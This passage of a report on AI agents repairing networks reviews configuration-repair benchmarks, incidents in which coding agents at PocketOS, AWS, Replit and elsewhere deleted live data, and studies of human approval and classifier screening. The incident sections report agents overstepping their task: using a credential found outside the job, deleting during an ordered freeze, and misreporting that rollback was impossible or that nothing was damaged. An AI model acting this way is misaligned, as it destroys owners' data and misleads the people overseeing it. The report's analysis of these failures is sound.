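They then inserted faults of 27 types, such as a mismatched subnet mask or a firewall rule that blocks everything. They made 27 sets of one fault type each and 50 combinations of two to eight faults, and placed all 77 in a small, a medium and a large network. On average, the faults changed less than half a percent of about 16,100 configuration lines but broke 6.8% of the specifications. In the worst case, they broke almost half.

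Each specification requires traffic from a router to do one of four things: reach a destination, not reach it, pass through a certain router on the way, or be spread over a certain number of paths. Protogeros and colleagues automatically extracted an average of about 12,700 specifications from each correct network. A model got the network's layout, the faulty configuration and the list of broken specifications in one prompt. It replied with a diagnosis and a set of edits but could not test them.

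Two scores describe the result:

```text
fix score       = fixed / (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)
regression rate = newly broken / (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)
```

In a hypothetical case, a fault breaks 40 specifications. The repair fixes 30 of them, leaves 10 unfixed and breaks 10 others. Of the 50 specifications broken by either the fault or the repair, 30 were fixed, so the fix score is 30/50 = 60%, and the regression rate is 10/50 = 20%. The model fixed 75% of what the fault broke, but its fix score is lower because the total includes the 10 specifications the repair broke.

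The formula leaves out every specification that held throughout, so the 20% is not the share of the network that the repair broke. In an average Cornetto network, ten specifications are less than 0.1% of the total. Both scores count every specification equally, whether it concerns a spare printer or the payment system. A repair counts as fully successful only if it fixes every violated specification and breaks no others.

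| Model | Average fix score | Average regression rate | Scenarios fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

The best model restored almost 60% of the broken behavior on average but fully resolved only about a quarter of the scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus fully resolved almost as many scenarios as GPT-5.2 with less than half the regression rate, so it would be the better choice of the two for a live network. A low regression rate means little without a reasonable fix score, because a model that changed nothing would have a regression rate of zero. The small model GPT-OSS-20B had a rate of only 2.0% but fixed almost nothing.

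Models often found one real fault and stopped. When a scenario had more faults, they identified a smaller share of them, though each claim was slightly more likely to be right. This is a good reason to repeat the original test after each repair. On the rented server described earlier, updating one program revealed a second fault. The larger models also usually did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, so an agent should read related settings even when it already suspects one page.

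These results don't carry over directly to a router's web page. Cornetto's models edited text and could see nearly every setting at once, while a browser agent has to find settings one page at a time and may click the wrong control. But an office with one router and one wrong value is much simpler than most of Cornetto's networks. Cornetto's faults are also synthetic, and its models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which would probably score higher. With any model, it matters whether the network is fully repaired or only improved.

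How researchers score a repair also greatly affects the results. Tseng and colleagues had agents propose repairs for emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. When the ticket described the fault correctly, Claude Code's proposals scored an average of 0.96 out of 1. Those networks were smaller than Cornetto's, the agent could investigate them while they ran, and it used a newer model. But another language model graded the proposals by comparing their text with the expected repair. Nobody applied them, so the test could not have detected side effects.

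### What tools and a verifier add

In June 2026, the same group published a follow-up, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), in which four models worked as agents. Each agent could read individual configuration files, edit a working copy and undo its edits, and had 30 steps per scenario. In some runs it could also call the verifier, which listed the specifications it had fixed, those still broken and those it had newly broken.

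| Model and setup | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, one prompt without tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, tools without verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, tools and verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, verifier, all information supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tools without verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tools and verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |
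| Qwen3.5-9B, verifier, all information supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% |

With the verifier, GPT-5 mini's regression rate fell from 4.4% to 1.3%, but its fix score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made it more cautious about editing. Some of that drop may be chance, since going from 20 steps to 30 also lowered the fix score by about two points, and the researchers mention randomness as a possible reason. Both scores improved for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, so the reduction in regressions is the more consistent result.

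GPT-5 mini did best when it got all the information at the start and could spend its steps on editing and checking. So safer repairs don't have to be less complete, at least for a model that can handle a long prompt. Qwen3.5-9B did worse when it got everything at the start, and its regression rate rose to 8.3% even with the verifier. The verifier also cut GPT-5 mini's cost per scenario from about 9 cents to about 5 cents, because without it the agent spent more steps reading long files.

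The agents had a large advantage that an office doesn't have, because their verifier used the same specifications as the final scoring and they could check their results before submitting. They called the verifier only two or three times per scenario on average, and many specifications remained broken. Someone repairing an office router might have a list of five or ten specifications, and an agent can pass all of them and still have broken something that isn't on the list.

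In the follow-up, the agents generally repaired more than the same models did with a single prompt, but their written diagnoses were less accurate and included more faults that didn't exist. An agent can make a good repair and explain it badly, which is another reason to judge a repair by how the network behaves rather than count a convincing explanation as a test result.

### Checking during the repair

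Cornetto scores only the finished configuration, but *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also checks the network after each of the agent's actions. A run counts as safe only if every intermediate state respects the rules of the task, for example by not disabling a working link. An agent that restores a broken connection still fails this test if it cut off another one on the way. The tested agents used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which are now old models, and got an average of 24% of the tasks right. Some reached a correct result through unsafe steps, while others avoided damage but didn't fix the fault.

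An agent can also look for new symptoms as it works, which seems easier than explaining them. In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, GPT-5 detected a problem in 89% of the emulated incidents, but identified the right device in only 68.7% and the right cause in 55.3%. Every incident contained a fault, so the 89% does not measure false alarms. GPT-5 was weakest on overloaded equipment, where it tended to stop at a vague explanation such as an unstable link. Pings may still succeed when equipment is overloaded, so the tests after a repair should include a real task, such as a phone call or a large download.

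That benchmark scores only diagnoses. Its developers plan to add Batfish so that agents can test a proposed repair before applying it, which would catch some unsafe steps. On a router that can be configured only through a web page, the agent can't try a change on a model first. It should therefore run the short list of tests after every Save, even partway through a repair, and stop as soon as a specification that held before fails.

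## Cases in which agents damaged live systems

The best-documented accidents with coding agents involved databases and cloud services. In each of the four cases below, an agent doing an ordinary job deleted live data or the system that held it. None of the agents changed a router and, as far as the accounts show, none used a browser tool, but the way the deletions happened is relevant to anyone who lets an agent repair a router.

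### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that two sets of credentials didn't match. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then decided by itself to delete a volume, Railway's name for the disk space that holds a service's data.

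The agent searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent Railway's API a single request containing the volume's ID, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

Railway's API carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane says the agent also broke written safety rules, both Cursor's and his own. The rule the agent later quoted covered destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it didn't literally apply to a request to Railway. It was also only text in the model's instructions, and no software enforced it.

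The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume, and the newest other copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because people wrote them at different times. Crane posted his more than 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on the three-month-old copy and Railway couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. Railway's Abdelwahab later wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway keeps separate off-site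 copies in case of a disaster, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

Such a rescue may not work for other kinds of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same help. The customer was told that the situations were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's API.

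Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's permissions. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* also criticises PocketOS for where it stored the token.

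The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence of what went wrong, although Crane treats it as proof. The agent wrote it after Crane asked for an explanation, so it may be a plausible story that fits the outcome. In it, the agent says it guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The deletion request itself is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway published the same one.

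### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

According to TechTarget, a Financial Times report on 19 February 2026 linked Amazon's AI tools to at least two outages, and Amazon issued a rebuttal the next day.

GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the newspaper's account and Amazon's response. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers let the coding agent Kiro change an AWS system in mid-December, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the group of cloud resources on which the system ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Several employees said it was the second disruption in recent months involving AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

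Other outlets add detail about the task and the access, though they may all rely on the same few sources. An article on the Japanese technology site @IT, *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, says the engineer wanted to fix a minor bug. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* says Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions, which were wider than intended. So the change went through without the usual approval from several people.

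Amazon says the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual change. It says the disruption affected one of 39 regions and one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon also says that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer contacted it about the disruption. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

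Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. So the disagreement is partly about where in the company the problem occurred.

The two accounts of the December event contradict each other less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times's account doesn't rule out a misconfigured role. Neither account explains how the engineers restored the service. Amazon hasn't published the agent's instructions or transcript, so outsiders can't judge how reasonable the deletion looked at the time.

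### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the agent from Replit, whose users create software by describing what they want. Replit gave each app one database for both testing and live use, and the agent could change it. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which nobody was to change anything.

According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, he had repeated this instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran some queries, got empty results and then ran commands that deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. @IT says the agent had concluded that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

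The agent should have been working on a separate database, and the freeze should have been enforced, not just requested in the conversation. SaaStr admits that nobody there had imagined the preview and live versions of the app would share a database. The app was still being built, and SaaStr doesn't mention any customers who couldn't work, so the practical damage was probably smaller than at PocketOS.

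The agent made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, says that a rollback includes database changes. SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also that it had no access to that documentation, so a mistake is just as likely. An agent that has just damaged a router could give similarly bad advice about repairing it, so the owner should check the manual before accepting that the old settings are lost.

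Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that they wouldn't enforce a freeze.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs free courses on data engineering, and its platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. The owner, alexeyondata, lost the database at about 11 p.m. on Thursday 26 February 2026 and describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The news coverage dates from March.

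He wanted Claude Code to move a different website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the website separate from the course platform's existing Terraform setup, but he combined them, which saved about $5 to $10 a month.

The accident then took four steps:

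1. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing, and Claude started to create duplicates.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the job and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
3. While Claude was doing this, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
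4. Claude said it couldn't finish the cleanup with individual commands and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. This sounded logical to him, so he let it run.

The command deleted the database, its visible snapshots, the private network and the load balancers. He had not turned on deletion protection for the database, kept a backup outside Terraform's management, or tested that he could restore one. He had also let the agent run commands without reading Terraform's plan himself.

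He upgraded his AWS support plan, which raised his bill by about 10%. A support engineer found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

This account comes from only one witness, but nobody disputes it. He writes, "This incident was my fault". He now runs every Terraform command himself, and each night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can be read.

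### Faulty access or faulty judgement

These accidents may have happened because someone gave the agent too much access or because the agent made a bad decision. An investigator can test each case by asking whether less access alone, or a better decision alone, would have prevented the damage.

| Case | Access that allowed the damage | Decision that caused it | Would narrower access have prevented it? | Would a better decision have prevented it? |
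|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token with full rights to the account | Deleting a volume to fix mismatched credentials | Yes | Yes |
| AWS | An engineer's role, wider than intended | Deleting and recreating an environment | Yes, according to Amazon | Yes, if the newspaper's account is correct |
| Replit | One database for testing and live use | Changing data during a freeze | Yes | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Rights to delete the live platform | Running a general deletion with the wrong state file | Yes, but the cleanup also needed rights to delete | Yes, by the agent or the owner |

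"User error" and "agent error" both explain the damage in every row, so they aren't really alternatives. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* makes this point about AWS. An agent made the mistake in that case, though a person with the same permissions could have made it too.

The access explanation fits AWS and Replit best, because a correct setup would have kept the agent away from the live system whatever it decided. It fits PocketOS less well. Crane hadn't given the agent the token for this job, so choosing the agent's permissions carefully wouldn't have been enough to protect him. He would also have had to find every credential the agent could read.

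At DataTalks.Club, the owner wanted the agent to delete duplicate resources. These were in the same AWS account as the live platform, so permission to delete one could easily include the other. Deletion protection on the database or a separate account for the new website would have been a better safeguard. Routers raise the same problem because an account that can correct the DNS field can usually also change the router's own address.

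In all four cases, the agent made a large deletion instead of a small repair, which the judgement explanation accounts for and the access explanation does not. One agent responded to mismatched credentials by deleting a volume, and another responded to a reported minor bug by deleting an environment. At DataTalks.Club, the agent switched to the general command when the individual ones failed. Abdelwahab has noticed that a person who makes a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue and can make things worse.

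Deleting and recreating is often sensible in software development, where a program can easily rebuild a test environment from files. A router's settings may exist only on the router. The agent's instructions should forbid the equivalent mistakes there: doing a factory reset to correct one wrong value, and deleting all the firewall rules to find the one that blocks the printer.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, suggests a third explanation. He calls these accidents "tool failures" because people should be able to delegate database work to an agent without worrying that it will delete everything. This explanation suits his employer, Prisma, which makes database tools. The PocketOS case partly supports it, since Railway later removed the danger by changing its API, with no change to the agent or the token. It fits the DataTalks.Club case less well,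 because `terraform destroy` worked as intended and the error was in the list of things to destroy.

These accidents differ from cases where an agent enters a system that nobody gave it access to. All four agents worked for the owner of the system they damaged, and even the PocketOS token belonged to PocketOS. Tighter permissions or a better undo would have helped. If an agent gets into a stranger's system, its user can't fix that system's permissions or restore its backups, and the main questions are why the agent went there and what should have confined it. PocketOS is a borderline case because the agent searched for a credential outside its task.

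### What a browser would have changed

At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway's API deleted a volume immediately, while its web dashboard scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and let the customer cancel it. If the agent had used the dashboard instead on Friday afternoon, the data would have survived until Sunday afternoon. Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time to cancel it. Railway (2026) has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

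The delay would have helped more than a confirmation page, because an agent that has decided to delete a volume will probably also click "Yes, delete". Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent with a browser can type the name, and it can approve the deletion by email if that browser is logged in to the owner's mail.

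The token worked with the API but wouldn't normally have opened the dashboard. To use the dashboard, the agent would also have needed a login or a browser profile in which Crane had already signed in.

A confirmation page might not have changed the outcome at DataTalks.Club, because the owner was watching, had accepted the agent's reasoning and would probably have approved the deletion. But AWS's web console would have shown the resources by name, and seeing the course database's name might have made him stop. `terraform destroy` deleted them all in one command. The accounts of the Replit and AWS incidents contain too little detail about possible web controls to support a comparison.

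Railway's dashboard also has its own agent, and the user must review and deploy any changes it proposes. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) believed that this agent had erased a live database. Railway's support bot looked at the screenshots and replied that the changes were marked "Discarded" and had never taken effect. But johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, says that the agent deleted a database and its disk when asked only to analyse a connection error. The user marked the thread as solved before anyone replied with an explanation, so it isn't clear whether the review step failed or the user approved the change without noticing the deletion.

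Few routers have a delay like Railway's 48-hour one, and a factory reset usually starts as soon as someone confirms it. If the page uses a JavaScript confirmation box, Claude in Chrome can't continue until a person dismisses it, although nobody designed these boxes to stop agents. If the page draws its own "Are you sure?" panel, the agent can click it like any other button.

### Later cases

Reports from July 2026 onwards show that these accidents have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), from the Russian security news site SecurityLab, describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Only part of the data was recovered from backups.

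CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) describes one of two cases from October 2026 that happened on developers' own computers. A Windows user had asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition. A helper agent decided to clear temporary files, got the command wrong and deleted 116 GB of personal files and projects over about 50 minutes. The user tried to stop it and got a message that the task had stopped, but the deletion continued. Claude Code then checked that the main folders still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders' contents were gone.

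That check is as weak as loading a router's admin page after a bad change. The attempt to stop the agent also failed, so if an agent seems out of control, the person should end its program or disconnect the device, then inspect the device itself before assuming the job has stopped.

Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes an agent that completed ten of eleven repairs correctly. For the last one, it had to rebuild a test folder containing 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the developer's real files. The agent deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 that were real work. It also damaged the local Git data that might have restored them. Unlike the agent in the previous case, it noticed the damage and told the developer to stop and read its message.

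A similar hidden dependency could mislead an agent on a network. For example, two Wi-Fi names may share one set of firewall rules, so deleting a rule for the guest network also removes it from the main one.

In Sweden, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of the television show *The Challenge* weeks before its release. The backup had also failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Amazon responded similarly, but TV4 has published even less detail, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent deleted the season.

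Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a University of Chicago law professor who asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had left a message saying that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered them from copies in Dropbox.

None of these later cases involved a network device. The closest example is the Brother printer described earlier, which lost its Wi-Fi details when Claude wrote zeros to unknown settings. The lack of reported cases is little reassurance, because few people may be using agents on routers so far, and someone who has to reset a home router after a failed repair has no reason to report it publicly.

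### Why these cases give no failure rate

These four cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how often agents work on live systems with permission to change them. The rate of disasters would be one in a thousand if agents had done 4,000 such jobs, and one in a million if they had done 4 million.

The number of failures is also uncertain, because a company may never mention a small deletion, while dozens of news sites can report a dramatic one. Some reports are wrong, as danniel-porto's apparently was. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, examined serious incidents over the 16 months to February 2026 and sorted them into six categories. According to @IT, these include leaked credentials and malicious add-ons as well as deletions. Such a collection shows what can go wrong, but its size depends on which incidents became public.

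People also disagree about which incidents to count. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, this reference was deleted before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. A count based on the first version of the documents would have been higher than one based on the second.

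Widespread use makes such counts even harder to interpret. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's management set a goal of 80% weekly use. If most engineers use an AI tool every week, it will have been involved in work before many outages, including ones it didn't cause. Amazon's description of Kiro's involvement as a "coincidence" would be reasonable for an outage the tool didn't cause. It is harder to accept for the December outage, in which the agent reportedly chose and carried out the deletion itself.

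The closest available figures to a rate of damage come from Anthropic's usage data, reported in @IT. They cover harmful actions that the user hadn't requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. @IT doesn't explain what these are percentages of, and they would be implausibly high as shares of all sessions. People also choose the mode themselves, so those who approve actions manually may be doing different work. An office therefore can't use these figures to estimate how likely an agent is to damage its router.

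Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These percentages measure how often a safeguard catches a dangerous command, not how often an agent produces one. The experiment used commands rather than clicks on a settings page.

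Surveys that ask companies about outages from AI-written code cover a different kind of failure. That code may have been reviewed and tested before a person released it, and the outage may have come weeks later. An agent that changes a firewall rule acts directly on the live system, often without a separate copy to test on. These surveys also usually count companies rather than changes, so they don't show the risk of a single change. If 30 out of 100 companies report at least one outage, a company that released ten AI-written changes counts the same as one that released 10,000. The answers also depend on whether respondents know which code a model wrote, and on whether they would call a case like Amazon's an AI failure or a user error.

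## Deciding which changes an agent may make without review

A network's owner has to decide how much an agent may do alone, even though the agent's failure rate is unknown. The main disagreement is about when a person should review a change.

### How much to delegate

Navan, who writes navan.dev, delegates nearly everything to agents that have a computer and all of Navan's credentials. They should come back only when the job is done or when only Navan can make the next decision. This saves a lot of time. When a home media server was converting video badly, Navan told an agent to move the work to a machine with a graphics card and never had to learn how. Navan accepts the risk, including agents "accidentally deleting everything". That is reasonable on someone's own machines, but in an office, colleagues and customers would share the loss without having agreed to the risk.

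Someone watching the agent can stop it before a wrong click, as Willison could during his Cloudflare search. But watching takes effort, and the agent may act too fast to be stopped. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a browser agent had to divide their attention between its written plan and the live page, which made them less aware of manipulative designs and increased their mental workload. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. On a router, someone still working out why the agent opened the DHCP page may miss the click on Apply.

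If the agent may only propose changes, a mistake does no harm until someone approves it. AWS made peer review mandatory for production access after its December outage. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, says engineers probably shouldn't have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". But if the office loses its connection at night and the approver is asleep, a correct repair waits until morning. The owner can reduce the delay by approving a few emergency steps in advance, such as switching to a backup connection.

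A wrong answer from a read-only agent may waste someone's time, but an agent with write access may take down the network. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed 185 sources on running networks and cloud services. They favour "broad read access, narrow write access", and would let an agent act alone only on low-impact changes with strong verification.

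If two changes pass all the checks but would treat some traffic differently, the request is ambiguous, and the agent must ask which one is intended instead of choosing. For example, two firewall rules might both keep guests away from the file server, but only one lets them use the printer.

For other changes, Bilal and colleagues suggest a risk score:

```text
risk = a × impact + b × novelty + c × (1 − coverage)
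```

Coverage measures how well the available tests check whatever the change affects. Suppose all three weights are 1 and each factor runs from 0 to 1. Reserving an address for a printer might score 0.05 for impact, 0.1 for novelty and 0.9 for coverage, which gives a risk of 0.25. Changing the router's own address might score 1, 0.6 and 0.5, which gives a risk of 2.1. With a limit of 0.5, the agent could make the first change without review but not the second. These numbers are invented. Each operator has to choose the weights and the limit, and the result is only as good as the operator's estimates. Working out the score does at least make someone notice when a change has no good test.

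This is the most defensible position for an office, but little direct evidence supports it. Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues examined, eight were read-only. The other five could propose changes or make limited ones, but nobody had tested any of them through the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Most home routers have no verifier, so a "well-verified" change to one means a change with a short test and a known way to undo it.

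People make mistakes in this work too. Bilal and colleagues cite studies in which network failures often had simple causes, including misconfigurations and side effects of other changes. Those studies don't measure how often a person's changes fail, so they can't show whether an agent is safer. Amazon argued that a person with the same role could have caused its outage, which is a reason to review changes by both people and agents. Even if an agent's changes fail no more often than a person's, it may cause more outages because it can make many more changes in an hour.

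### Whether people read what they approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. The higher rejection rate for plans does suggest that people examine a whole plan more critically than a single step, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

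The experiment described earlier, in which Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is stronger evidence. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. However, the testers worked in a test environment where they had little to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The harmful-action rates mentioned earlier, 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode, are shares of sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, so they don't show how often an ordinary session causes damage.

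Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on Anthropic's usage data, new users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more freedom as they gain experience.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what an agent may do without review, suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver as well as from growing trust. Software that learns from past approvals could then stop asking about actions that nobody had properly considered. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal.

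*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports aren't a random sample of agent use, but they show that too many prompts and unclear prompts can both lead to damage.

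A vendor survey suggests a similar problem with code review. A January 2026 SonarSource report, cited by TechTarget, surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool and benefits from such a finding. The survey also concerned code, which developers can still test before release, rather than changes to a live device.

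Human approval did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on review by a model, and a third set rules in advance. The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the model. Individual approval therefore blocked 5.6 points more than the model, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue.

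Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules didn't settle what the agent could do. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. An owner who writes rules for a router should therefore decide in advance what the agent may do and what it may never do, and keep "ask" for a few changes that someone will have time to examine.

### What a reviewer can judge

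A reviewer makes better decisions when the request explains what the change will do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send a file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, but it has built the file from raw invoice rows. Each participant used one of four displays:

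| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

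Most of the improvement came from extra information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, and even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A list of old and new values is roughly equivalent to the second display. In the DNS example, a reviewer could confirm that 192.168.1.1 would replace 192.168.1.53 without realising that the printer's name would still not work. The note needs another line, such as "All office devices will use the router for name lookups. Names stored only on the old machine will remain unavailable."

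A screenshot can show that the agent typed the right value on the right page, but not which hidden fields the form will send or what else depends on the setting. People may also miss mistakes even when they have screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a browser agent that lists its steps and shows screenshots. When they used it to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed only two.

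In a test with 12 people, a redesigned display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small, but they are a good reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the agent is right.

Tests don't help much if they can't reveal the fault. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. Before approving a change, the reviewer should name a test that would fail if the change were wrong. For the DNS repair, that test could be a name lookup from an office PC that has renewed its lease.

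### Screening by a second model

A classifier doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment its block rate didn't change with session length. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons more carefully before deciding.

Anthropic tested this two-stage check on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real ones in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the excessive ones. Both stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4% but missed 17%. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different.

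In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the shared history. A similar mistake on a router would be to treat "fix the Wi-Fi" as permission for a factory reset.

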